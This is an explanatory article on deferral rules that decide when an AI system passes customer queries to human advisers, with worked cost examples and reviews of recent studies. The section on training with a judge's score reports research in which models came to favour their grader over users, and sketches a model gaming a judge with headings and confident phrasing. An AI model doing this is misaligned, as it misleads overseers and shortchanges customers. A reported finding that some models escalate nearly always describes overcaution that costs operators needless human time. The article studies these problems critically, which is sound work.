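An average delay cost of $6 is too high on a quiet morning and too low when ten customers are waiting. The study of congested experts that Saketos and colleagues published in October 2026 works out how the price of deferral should follow the queue. Time passes in rounds, with at most one new query in each, and the cost of a round is

c_hold · B + c_exp · A + c_e · (1 − A) · (1 − Y).

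Here B is the number of queries already waiting, and c_hold is the cost of keeping one query waiting for one round. A is 1 if the system defers the new query and 0 otherwise, and c_exp is the expert's fee. Y is 1 if the model's answer is right, and c_e is the cost of an error. The queue grows by one with each deferral and shrinks as the experts finish queries.

With b queries waiting, the full price of a deferral is

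M(b) = c_exp + expected increase in all later costs from adding one query to the queue.

The system should defer when the expected cost of the model's error, c_e · (1 − h), is greater than M(b), where h is the chance that the model is right. Dividing by c_e gives a threshold on h:

defer when h < 1 − M(b) / c_e.

M rises with the length of the queue because the new query waits behind more queries and delays any others deferred before the queue clears. Saketos and colleagues prove that the threshold falls as the queue gets longer.

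In their main experiments an error costs 1, an expert costs 0.25 and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a query in any round. If no more queries are going to arrive, the formula becomes

M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03 · (b + 0.65) / 0.35.

The threshold is then 0.69 when the queue is empty, 0.44 with three queries waiting and 0.09 with seven. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should go to an expert when the queue is empty and to the customer in the other two cases.

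Saketos and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence signal. They then simulated up to 200,000 queries drawn from two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The system had to learn how reliable each confidence level was from the experts' answers alone. When queries arrived faster than experts could answer them, the rules that accounted for the queue generally had far lower excess costs than the rules that ignored it. When experts answered every deferred query before the next one arrived, accounting for the queue made no difference.

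Accounting well for the queue doesn't make up for a poor estimate of the model's reliability. On the medical questions, when all of a model's answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that accounted for the queue but treated the share of matching answers as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning rule. On the mathematics problems, where that share was a better estimate of the chance of being right, the same rule did about as well as the basic learning rule.

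The queue formula also assumes that experts are always right. For experts who make mistakes, the builder should replace c_e · (1 − h) with V · g(x) and leave M(b) on the other side of the rule. This correction matters most when the queue is long. On a busy day in the support centre, when a human answer costs $14, a builder who assumed perfect advisers would value deferring C at $28, E at $22 and B at $16, and would defer all three. The true values are $4, $16 and $12. Deferring all three would give a net utility of $110, compared with $122 for deferring only E and $120 for deferring nothing.

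If advisers get less careful as the queue grows, as the reviewers in the software company may have done, then g(x) falls while M(b) rises, and the system should cut deferrals even faster. Saketos and colleagues also give every query the same service time, though they suggest that low-confidence queries may take experts longer. A vague complaint like C could easily take an adviser twice as long as a normal question, and the customers behind it would wait longer.

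## Turn the utility into a loss that can be trained

A builder can use the grades and prices to calculate what each training query would have cost under either decision. The loss is ℓ₁ = V · (1 − q₁) + k₁ when the model keeps the query and ℓ₂ = V · (1 − q₂) + k₂ when the system defers. For query B, these are $16 and $12. The rule must also work on new, ungraded queries, so a computer must learn to predict the better decision from the information available when the decision is made.

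Minimising the total loss directly doesn't work well. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. But a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which direction to move in. The main methods each replace the yes-or-no decision with something smoother.

### Predict the gain

The most direct way is to train a small separate scorer to predict the gain from deferral and compare its prediction with the threshold. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, did this for pairs of Google's FLAN-T5 models. Their scorer took as input the probabilities the small model assigned to each token of its own answer. For tasks with a right answer, they used logistic loss and a training target of 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation,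 they used squared error, and the target was the difference between the two models' scores on BLEURT, a learned metric of translation quality.

They trained a scorer because simple confidence measures depend on length. Adding up the log probabilities of all tokens makes long answers look doubtful, and averaging them makes the system defer too many short answers. On trivia questions, deferring by the sum did 13% worse than deferring at random, averaged over all deferral rates, while the trained scorer did 15% better. The models got few of these questions right, so the percentages make a small absolute difference look large. On French-to-English translation, the sum did 2.8% better than random deferral and the scorer did 3.0% better.

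The 0-or-1 target counts the answers that the large model would fix but ignores the ones it would spoil. Say the large model fixes 20% of the answers to one kind of question and spoils none, and fixes 25% of another kind but spoils 15%. The net gains are 0.20 and 0.10, but the scorer learns 0.20 and 0.25, so it scores the second kind higher even though the first gains more. A target of 1 for a fix, −1 for a spoiled answer and 0 otherwise avoids this error.

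Bouchard compared that three-valued target with the more common one, whether the current model is right. The figures below give the percentage points a two-model cascade gained over the best single model on the same budget, when the scorer's input was a numerical summary of the question and answer.

| Benchmark | Trained on correctness | Trained on gain |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.33 | 2.30 |
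| TriviaQA | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Gain targets did better on four of the five. Some of the difference may come from the fitting method, since the correctness scorers used logistic regression and the gain scorers used a form of linear regression. When the scorers used token probabilities as input instead, the gain target added at most 0.6 points. The best untrained confidence measure beat both gain scorers on MMLU and SimpleQA, although nobody would know in advance which measure would be best. Each scorer was trained on fewer than 1,000 queries, which probably limited the performance of all of them.

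Gain targets generally didn't make longer cascades worthwhile. With the scorers in the last column, allowing a third model lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Overfitting seems to be part of the reason, because a longer cascade has more thresholds to set on the same few queries. A builder with one cheap model and one team of advisers can ignore this, but anyone who puts two or three models in front of the advisers should test whether the extra ones help.

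For free text, squared error is the right default loss. Let z = q₂ − q₁ be the graded gain on a training query x, and let s(x) be the scorer's prediction of that gain. The s(x) that minimises the average of (s(x) − z)² is the average gain on queries like x, which is what the deferral rule needs. Each training query needs only one graded answer from each side, because the noise averages out over similar queries.

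Other losses can lead to a different deferral decision. Suppose an adviser improves 40% of the replies to some type of question by 0.60 and the rest not at all. The average gain is 0.24, worth $9.60, so deferring is worthwhile. A model trained to minimise absolute error would instead predict the median gain, which is zero, and would answer all of these questions itself.

A scorer that predicts quality rather than dollars also doesn't need retraining when prices change. If the price of an adviser's answer rises from $8 to $10, the builder only has to raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25.

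### Surrogate losses for graded costs

A gain scorer is trained to be as accurate on queries that nobody would defer as on those near the threshold. We can instead train the decision itself with a surrogate loss, a smooth loss used in place of one that training can't minimise directly. Let s(x) now be a score, with the system deferring when s(x) is positive.

Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive loss takes a cost for every option and weights each option by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. With only two answerers, the more expensive one gets no weight, and the loss is

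|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| · log(1 + e^(−s)) if deferring is cheaper,

|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| · log(1 + e^s) if keeping the query is cheaper.

Every training query gets a label, "defer" or "keep", and a weight equal to the dollars that a wrong decision would cost. In the example where deferring improves 40% of replies, 60% of the training queries are labeled "keep", so an unweighted classifier would keep them all. But deferring saves $16 when it helps and wastes $8 when it doesn't. The weighted totals are 0.4 × $16 = $6.40 for deferring and 0.6 × $8 = $4.80 for keeping, so the system defers.

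In their work on deferral for numerical predictions, Mao and colleagues use both costs in full. With one expert and the logistic loss, theirs becomes

ℓ₁ · log(1 + e^(−s)) + ℓ₂ · log(1 + e^s).

The first term pushes the score up in proportion to the loss from the model's answer, and the second pushes it down in proportion to the loss from deferring. They balance at s = log(ℓ₁ / ℓ₂), which is positive exactly when deferring has the lower loss.

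| Query | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred | Label and weight (Mozannar and Sontag) | Best score (Mao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $10 | Keep, $6 | −0.92 |
| B | $16 | $12 | Defer, $4 | 0.29 |
| C | $28 | $32 | Keep, $4 | −0.13 |
| D | $10 | $14 | Keep, $4 | −0.34 |
| E | $22 | $14 | Defer, $8 | 0.45 |

Both losses lead to deferring B and E, but only the sign of the score is reliable. Deferring C loses $4 and so does deferring D, yet their scores differ. A query with losses of $12 and $8 scores 0.41 and one with losses of $30 and $22 scores 0.31, though deferring the second saves twice as much. A centre that defers a fixed share of queries has to rank them by how much deferral saves, so it should use a gain scorer.

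Mao and colleagues tested their losses on predicting airfoil noise, house prices and concrete strength, so the evidence for text is indirect. With one expert and no penalty for using it, training the predictor and the deferral rule together gave squared errors of 19.0, 14.9 and 104.4 on the three datasets. Training only the rule, with the predictor fixed, gave 18.6, 16.3 and 114.7, while the predictor alone gave 23.4, 22.7 and 120.2. Most of the differences between the two training methods are within the variation across three runs. These results suggest that a builder with a closed language model can get a decent deferral rule without retraining the model.

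### What consistency promises

Nearly every paper that proposes a surrogate loss includes a proof that the loss is consistent. This means that minimizing it, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scorer, also minimizes the deferral loss. Without consistency, more data could lead to a worse rule.

The guarantee is weaker for real scorers, which are restricted. Mao (2025) notes in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that Mozannar and Sontag's original loss for labels is consistent, but that later work found a problem when the builder allows only certain kinds of model and rule. Minimising the loss can then miss a perfect combination of the two even though an allowed one exists.

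Mao and colleagues also bound how far a half-trained rule can fall short. For the logistic loss, the bound on the excess deferral loss is proportional to

√((largest ℓ₁ + largest ℓ₂) × excess surrogate loss).

In the five-query example, the largest possible losses are $40 and $48. If a severe error costs $10,000, these rise to about $10,000 and $10,008, and the bound for the same excess surrogate loss becomes 15 times weaker. Rare, expensive mistakes are therefore hard to train on as well as to measure, which is another reason to handle them with a fixed rule.

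These theorems cover only the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that the builder supplies, not the outcome for the customer. If the judge's scores are biased towards model-written text, more data only makes the system more certain of the wrong decision on queries like B, so the builder has to correct the scores before training.

### Density ratios

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, train a rule whose threshold can move afterwards. They imagine two versions of the stream of queries, one tilted towards queries that the model handles well and the other towards queries that the expert handles well. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the system defers a query that looks more typical of the expert's version. Each training query appears in both versions, with weights

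e^(−model's loss / γ) and e^(−expert's loss / γ),

where γ, the temperature, controls how strong the tilt is. The loss here is 1 − q, and the cost of asking the expert enters only through the threshold.

If the quality of each answer is predictable from the query, the ratio of the two weights is e^(−g/γ), so a lower ratio means a larger gain. With γ = 0.5, the value in most of the experiments, the deferral threshold of 0.20 becomes a ratio of 0.67. B (0.55) and E (0.45) are below it, so both go to an adviser. C and D (both 0.82) and A (0.90) are above it.

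When answer quality varies, the method favours the less predictable answerer. The three advisers would write answers worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.70, but averaging the exponential weights treats them like one adviser who always scores 0.77. If the model scores 0.52, the true gain from deferring is 0.18 and the query should stay with the model, but the measured gain is 0.25 and the query goes to an adviser. Soen and colleagues include this error in their general bound. They prove exact consistency only for right-or-wrong scoring, and even in that case each answerer needs its own temperature if asking the expert costs anything.

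Their experiments used image classifiers, so they didn't test text either. On clean data, all the methods did about equally well. With mislabelled images, rare classes or a specialist expert, the density-ratio loss generally came first or second. Directly predicting the gain beat it in two of these settings but failed badly in another, where the expert specialised in certain kinds of tissue image. The choice of loss seems to matter less than the quality of the scores that go into it, at least when the data are clean.

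### Tune a few thresholds on a smooth risk

A team may already have a confidence score and want to set only the cut-offs. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade, a query passes from a small model to a large one and then to a human, with three thresholds along the way. They want to minimise

P(error when the system answers) + λ_c · average computing cost + λ_a · P(handing over to a human),

where the first term counts errors as a share of all queries. To make this smooth, they replace each yes-or-no test with an S-shaped curve, σ(k · (score − threshold)). With k = 20, a query whose score is 0.02 above the threshold counts as 60% above it and 40% below. A small move in the threshold now changes the loss a little, so training has a direction to follow.

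Their printed training formula contains a slip. It starts from 1 minus the share of correct answers, which counts every handover to a human as an error. With their λ_a of 0.1, a handover then adds 1.1 to the loss instead of 0.1. A wrong answer adds only 1, not counting computing, so sending an answer that is certain to be wrong gives a lower loss than handing over. Anyone copying the method can fix this by summing the errors only over the queries that the models answer. The code behind the experiments may well do this already.

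The correct version still treats the human as a fixed fee. For team utility, let w(x) = σ(k · (s(x) − t)) be the smoothed decision to defer, and choose the threshold t that minimises the average of

(1 − w(x)) · ℓ₁(x) + w(x) · ℓ₂(x).

Fanconi and van der Schaar use the models' own confidence scores, adjusted using 100 examples, to estimate how often the models are right. The tuned thresholds can only be as good as that adjustment. On three of four sets of multiple-choice questions, the cascade had a lower total risk over 1,000 queries than either model paired with a human. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions where the confidence scores were poor, it showed no clear advantage.

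With one or two thresholds and a few thousand graded queries, a builder can skip the smoothing and try every value. Bouchard did this for cascades of up to five models. Smoothing is worthwhile when the thresholds must keep adjusting in a live system. Even then, the builder should test the final rule with yes-or-no decisions, because a real query can't be partly deferred.

### Train the model to escalate

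An AI agent in the middle of a task often decides for itself whether to go ahead or ask someone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compared such decisions with the cheapest policy. If a wrong action costs c_w and a person's time costs c_l, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − c_l / c_w.

This is Chow's rule, assuming the person is never wrong. If an adviser costs $8 and an error costs $40, the confidence threshold is 80%.

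In the experiment, eight models answered yes-or-no questions from four sets of records, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each question came with a sentence stating how often a simple rule predicts such cases correctly. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time. Dividing $8 by 1 minus this threshold gives the price of error implied by the model's behaviour.

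| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied price of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $42 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $53 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A firm that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money would also change the weight placed on errors fivefold, probably without noticing. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The values over 100% come from extending a fitted straight line, so they show only that these two models escalated most of the time even when the signal was very accurate. These models are old by now, but there is no reason to assume that newer ones match a firm's own weighting.

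The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, the escalation rates implied average accuracy estimates from 76% to 97%, while the true averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's implied average of 80% was close to its true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan questions and up to 27 points too high when it judged whether comments were toxic.

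Telling the models the relative losses helped only some of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They then counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
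| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every dataset, and 100% of the time on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

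That result depended on the signal, because the training taught the model to calculate with an accuracy figure but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the signal, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its decisions were then right about 84% of the time across six cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% of the time at the ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters.

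A support centre that has a reliable estimate of the gain can compare it with 0.20 in one line of code. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an agent that has to decide at many points during a long task, but it still requires an estimate of the gain, which for free text has to include how well the person would do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju leave human performance out of their tasks because they treat the human's preference as the truth.

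Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, could in principle teach both the estimate and the decision, but the reward has to be the team utility. If the builder rewards only the quality of the delivered answer, the model will escalate whenever the person would answer even slightly better.

### When nobody sees the other answer

All of these routes need q₂ for queries that the old system didn't defer. If the more expensive answerer is a model, the builder can run it on every query. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, ran a cheap and a strong agent from start to finish on every training task. These runs don't show whether the strong agent could have rescued a task partway through, after the cheap agent's mistakes. So when only the strong agent succeeded, another model read the cheap agent's attempt and marked the stretch where a handover looked useful and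 still in time.

Their handover score multiplies the chance that the strong agent succeeds by the chance that the warning signs have passed the point for handing over. The first factor keeps hopeless tasks, such as query C, with the cheap agent. In their simulation, this policy completed 73.5% of tasks, compared with 62% to 66% for three other policies at the same cost.

With human advisers, the builder usually has only the log of deferred queries, and learning from it without correction can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the old rule deferred C and E, the two queries with the weakest model answers, and the adviser scored 0.40 and 0.85 on them, an average of 0.625. If the builder assumes this average for the other queries, the gain from deferring B appears to be 0.025 instead of 0.30. The new rule correctly stops deferring C, but it never defers B, so the log never includes an adviser's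 answer to B that would reveal the error. The same problem affects Fanconi and van der Schaar's system, which receives true answers only when it hands a query over, and the queue-aware rule of Saketos and colleagues.

The remedy is to defer a small random share of the queries that the rule would keep. If 10,000 queries a month are split equally among the five kinds, the old rule keeps the 6,000 from A, B and D. Deferring 2% of those at random gives 120 adviser replies. Each costs $2 more than it brings in on average, or $240 a month in total. Learning that B should go to an adviser is worth $4 on each of B's 2,000 queries, or $8,000 a month.

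Those 120 replies represent 6,000 queries, so each needs a weight of 50 in training, which is 1 divided by its 2% chance of deferral. Queries that the rule always defers have a weight of 1. Weighting changes the advisers' average quality in this log from 0.63 to 0.79, the true average over all five kinds. The system has to record the chance of deferral when it makes each decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Chats in which workers stepped in on their own, as some did at Taobao, have no known chance of deferral and don't belong in the weighted sample.

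Large weights make the results noisy, since one odd reply counts 50 times. The builder can reduce the noise by first predicting every query's human quality, then applying the weights only to the prediction errors, much as PPI++ does with a judge's scores. Raising the random share near the threshold also helps, because a better estimate is most likely to change a decision there.

The builder should be cautious about changing the rule until enough replies come in. If gains on similar queries typically vary by 0.3, then with 40 adviser replies to B, its estimated gain is 0.30 ± 0.09. The low end is 0.21, just above the threshold of 0.20, so the centre can start deferring B. With 20 replies the margin is ±0.13 and the low end is 0.17, so B stays with the model. For queries that already go to a person, the centre should stop deferring only when the high end of the estimate falls below 0.20. The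 centre still needs to defer some queries at random, because otherwise B would stay with the model for good.

### Training on a judge's score

A small scorer trained on a judge's grades learns the judge's errors but doesn't change the answers. Training the language model on those grades is riskier, because the model can change its answers to suit the judge.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this. A model that writes what its grader likes may think that users like it too, so the researchers trained models on made-up documents saying that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, to see which side the models took. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The later versions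 sided more with the grader. Rewarding a model with a judge's score sets up the same kind of training, though the experiment did not involve deferral.

In a deferral system, this would also be hard to notice. Suppose training teaches the model to add headings and confident phrases, which raise the judge's score by 0.12 on every query without helping anyone. The measured gain from deferring B falls from 0.30 to 0.18, so the system stops deferring it and loses $4 each time. The dashboard would still show higher model quality and a lower wage bill.

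Correcting the judge once, before training, won't prevent this, because the correction was fitted to the old model's answers. After each round of training, people need to grade a fresh random sample of the new model's answers, and the builder has to refit the correction and the deferral rule. Those human grades must not be used in the reward.

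## Check how far the choices change which queries are deferred

Two people in the same firm can agree on the formula for team utility and still disagree about the pass mark, the judge or the price of an adviser's time. The disagreement can greatly change which queries are deferred or make no difference. Comparing the two versions on a few hundred logged queries is enough to find out.

### How to compare two definitions

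The builder scores one set of answers twice:

1. Draw a random sample of logged queries, including ones that the old system kept, and collect both the model's answer and an adviser's answer to each.
2. Score both answers under each definition, and work out what deferring each query would add, which is V · g(x) minus the extra cost.
3. Let each definition defer the same share of queries, starting with those where deferral adds most, and compare the two sets.
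4. Let each definition defer every query where deferral adds something, and compare the sets again. Keep the prices the same for both unless a price is the choice under test.
5. Calculate how much utility each definition loses by following the other's choices.

The comparison at equal deferral rates shows whether the definitions rank queries differently. The comparison at equal prices also reflects differences in units, such as when a judge's scores make every gain smaller.

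For two sets of deferred queries, let

overlap = 2 × (queries in both sets) / (queries in the first set + queries in the second).

When two rules defer the same share of queries, their overlap is the fraction of queries deferred by one that the other also defers. Luo and colleagues call this the hit rate. Two rules that each defer 30% of queries at random will overlap by about 30%, so 30% is the chance baseline at that deferral rate. With 400 queries and a deferral rate of 40%, an overlap of 75% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

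Agreement over all queries is a worse measure, because two rules that defer very little agree on nearly every query, even if they defer different ones. Moslem and Kelleher list a similar metric, routing accuracy, which is the share of queries sent to the best model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three routers on data where the smallest of four models was the right choice 79.3% of the time. All three scored about 79.3% by sending almost every query to the smallest model.

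The loss from following definition 2 when definition 1 is right is

loss = U₁(S₁) − U₁(S₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sets that the two definitions defer and U₁ is total utility under definition 1. At equal prices, this is the sum of |V · g(x) − extra cost| over the queries on which they disagree. The builder should compare the loss with what deferral adds, not with total utility. In the five-query example, deferring B and E raises utility from $120 to $132. A rule that earns $128 gets 97% of the total but only two thirds of the $12 that deferral adds.

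Running the same judge twice also gives a baseline for how much a definition overlaps with itself. If the queries deferred in the two runs overlap by only 80%, an overlap of 78% with another definition is little evidence that the definitions differ. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) similarly tests how stable each router's choices are across repeated trials.

In a live chat, the answer a customer gets changes the next question, so a comparison on logged queries shows little about what would have happened later in the chat. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests routers on recorded conversations and also in sessions where a simulated user responds to each reply.

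### Six definitions on five queries

The table compares the baseline with five alternatives. The weakest-answer rule assumes that advisers are always right. The pass mark makes an answer worth $40 if it scores at least 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The biased judge adds 0.15 to the scores of model-written text, and the queue adds $6 to the cost of each human answer. The last row makes a full-quality answer to query C worth $120. The derivations are in "Decide what counts as a good answer" for the pass mark, "Score answers with a judge model" for the bias, "Put a price on human time and waiting" for the queue and "Put a price on mistakes" for query C.

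| Definition | Defers if limited to two | Defers at its own price | Overlap with baseline at own price | Baseline utility lost by following it | Its own utility lost by following the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | B, E | B, E | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Weakest answers | C, E | B, C, D, E | 67% | $8 | $22 |
| Pass mark of 0.8 | Any two of B, D, E | B, D, E | 80% | $4 | $32 |
| Biased judge | B, E | E | 67% | $4 | $2 |
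| Priced waiting | B, E | E | 67% | $4 | $2 |
| High-value C | E, and either B or C | B, C, E | 80% | $4 | $4 |

The two loss columns apply when each definition defers at its own price. All six definitions then defer query E, and none defers A. B stays with the model if the judge favours model-written text or if customers have to queue. C goes to an adviser if the customer is valuable or if the builder wrongly assumes that advisers are perfect. D goes to an adviser if the definition uses a pass mark or if the builder makes that same assumption.

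If the centre always defers exactly two queries, neither the biased judge nor the queue changes which two it defers, so a manager with a fixed number of advisers on shift can worry less about both.

E and A are stable only across these six definitions. A pass mark of 0.93, for example, would defer only A. Combining choices can also change the result. With both the biased judge and the queue, E's measured gain is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.35, so the centre defers nothing. The builder should therefore test the most likely pairs of choices as well as single ones.

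The last two columns also help when nobody can settle a question in time. For D, wrongly deferring costs $4 and wrongly keeping it costs $32, so deferring has the lower expected cost if the chance that the pass mark is right is more than one in nine.

Three policies in this example earn exactly $128 under the baseline: deferring E alone; deferring B, C and E; and deferring B, D and E. The last two also have the same deferral rate, so an evaluation that reported only utility and deferral rate would show identical results for both, even though one sends C to the adviser and the other sends D.

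### Studies that used more than one metric

Most published checks change the metric and see whether the averages move. Soiffer and colleagues did this for their cascades, which defer when several small models disagree in meaning. They first scored the output against reference answers, then repeated the test with two metrics that need no reference. G-Eval uses a GPT model to grade summaries, and COMETKiwi is a trained scorer for translations. Each cascade could use 40% of the compute of the large model, Llama 3.1 70B.

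| Task and metric | Cascade using agreement | Cascade using word probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, ROUGE-L (reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| News summaries, G-Eval (no reference) | 3.99 | 3.99 | 4.10 |
| French to English, BLEURT (reference) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| French to English, COMETKiwi (no reference) | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.747 |

Soiffer and colleagues conclude that agreement keeps its advantage, which is true of speed. To reach 98% of the large model's summary quality, the agreement cascade took 4.0 seconds under ROUGE-L and 3.9 under G-Eval, while the other cascade took 5.1 and 5.0. But its small lead in summary quality disappeared under G-Eval, and its lead in translation was only 0.001 under COMETKiwi.

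The best small model also depended on the metric. Among cascades with a single small model, Qwen 2.5 7B was best for summaries under ROUGE-L and Llama 3.1 8B under G-Eval. For translation it was the other way round. Changing the first model very probably changes which queries are deferred, but Soiffer and colleagues don't report the overlap.

A quality metric can badly distort a deferral rule, as one result from Soiffer and colleagues shows. FLAN-T5-Large, with under a billion parameters, scored 0.296 on ROUGE-L for the news summaries, well above the 70B model's 0.267. In a small sample, they found that it made more factual errors than the larger models and mostly matched the clipped style of the references. A builder who used ROUGE-L as the quality score would conclude that deferring from FLAN-T5 to the 70B model makes the summaries worse on average.

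In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgment. Their system picks among four models, of which GPT-4-Turbo is the most expensive, and moves up a level when the chosen model's output seems uncertain. To train the router for support replies, they counted a reply as good enough if it had a BERTScore of at least 0.65, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference reply. Three experts then rated 200 answers for each of two writing tasks.

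| | Support replies | Financial summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
| GPT-4-Turbo alone | 72.4 | 48.7 |
| Routed system | 69.7 | 46.9 |
| Human rating out of 5, GPT-4-Turbo alone | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Human rating out of 5, routed system | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Routed answer better / tied / worse | 8% / 65% / 27% | 11% / 65% / 24% |

Guo and colleagues say that BERTScore exaggerates differences in quality but ranks the models correctly. Their figures don't support the first claim. For support replies, the BERTScore gap is 0.027, while the gap in human ratings is 0.05 after the 1 to 5 ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If full quality is worth $40, these gaps are worth $1.08 and $2.00. On the second claim, they give no human ratings of the cheaper models on their own, but they do report that the router's decisions agreed with human judgment in 84% to 87% of cases and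 that most of the disagreements were unnecessary escalations. About a quarter of the routed answers were worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, so this probably means that people accepted slightly worse answers as good enough.

The pass marks had a large effect on how much the system deferred. Lowering them all by 10% cut GPT-4-Turbo's share of queries from 5% to 2%, and raising them by 10% increased it to 14%.

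In an eight-week trial at a financial firm's customer service division, the system handled about 5,000 queries a day and cut computing costs by 58%. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4-Turbo at $8 per thousand, apparently meaning queries, so the saving is about $23 a day. But the share of queries passed on to a person rose from 3.1% to 4.2%, or about 55 more a day. At $8 each, those cost $440 a day. The trial wasn't randomised, so harder queries may explain some of the rise. Even so, the trial would be a clear success if the utility counted only computing costs, but might well be a loss in team utility, which includes human time.

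### Whether the same queries were chosen

Two definitions can give similar averages but defer different queries. *ParetoBandit* (2026) tests this for a choice among three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three judge models scored the same answers to 2,000 prompts with nearly identical instructions. All three judges' average scores ranked Gemini first, Mistral second and Llama third. But on individual prompts, DeepSeek-R1 picked the same best model as GPT-4.1-mini only 51% of the time, and the same one as Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48% of the time.

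*ParetoBandit* describes the practical cost as small, because following one judge's favourites earns at least 95.8% of another judge's best possible score. That percentage has the same flaw as the 97% in the five-query example. The better comparison is with sending every prompt to Gemini, which requires no judge:

| Policy | Scored by DeepSeek-R1 | Scored by GPT-4.1-mini | Scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
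|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemini | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-R1's favourites | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's favourites | 0.926 | 0.979 | 0.915 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's favourites | 0.926 | 0.953 | 0.948 |

In all six cases where one judge picks the model for each prompt and another scores the output, the result is slightly worse than always using Gemini. The mismatch between judges therefore removes all the gain from choosing a model per prompt. Ties may explain some of this, because most scores lie between 0.8 and 1 and a tie can send the prompt to a weaker model. The comparison also ignores cost, which is the main reason to use the smaller models.

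*ParetoBandit* adds that the judges mostly disagree where the models are nearly tied, so choosing the wrong model loses little quality. Its figures support this for the full ranking of the three models but not for the choice of the best one. Where DeepSeek-R1's scores showed a gap of less than 0.05 between models, GPT-4.1-mini agreed on the best model 57.5% of the time. Where the gap was at least 0.30, it agreed 56.3% of the time. Where the gap is large, the judges probably all give Llama a low score but still disagree about whether Gemini or Mistral did better.

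A trained router should be less sensitive than this, because it learns from many similar prompts and much of the noise averages out. *ParetoBandit*'s router learned under all three judges, cutting the shortfall from the best possible score by 52% to 61% compared with random choice. But each judge scored the router it had trained, so these figures don't show whether the three routers chose the same models.

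*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar problem with single decisions. One judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with true quality, but using the judge to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt recovered only 2.2% of the possible improvement. A judge can get a high overall correlation just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

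Luo and colleagues' translation data show a smaller effect from a different choice, deferring the weakest answers instead of those with the largest gains. The 75% overlap on general text barely changed on medical text (74%) and colloquial text (73%), and ranking by weakness again kept nearly 80% of the improvement over random selection. All these figures come from one automatic metric, so they don't show the effect of changing the metric.

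Garg and Sagtani's data show why the comparison needs both equal rates and equal prices. They scored the same answers to two multiple-choice tests in two ways, with a judge model and by checking the chosen letter.

| Gain from replacing Gemma 4's smallest model with its largest | Judge model | Letter check |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

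If each test is treated as one type of query, a firm that can defer only one type would choose the medical questions under either score, so the overlap is 100% at equal deferral rates. But with a deferral threshold of 0.20, the firm would defer both types under the letter check and only the medical questions under the judge. If the letter check is right and a correct answer is worth $40, using the judge loses the firm $3.56 on every general question.

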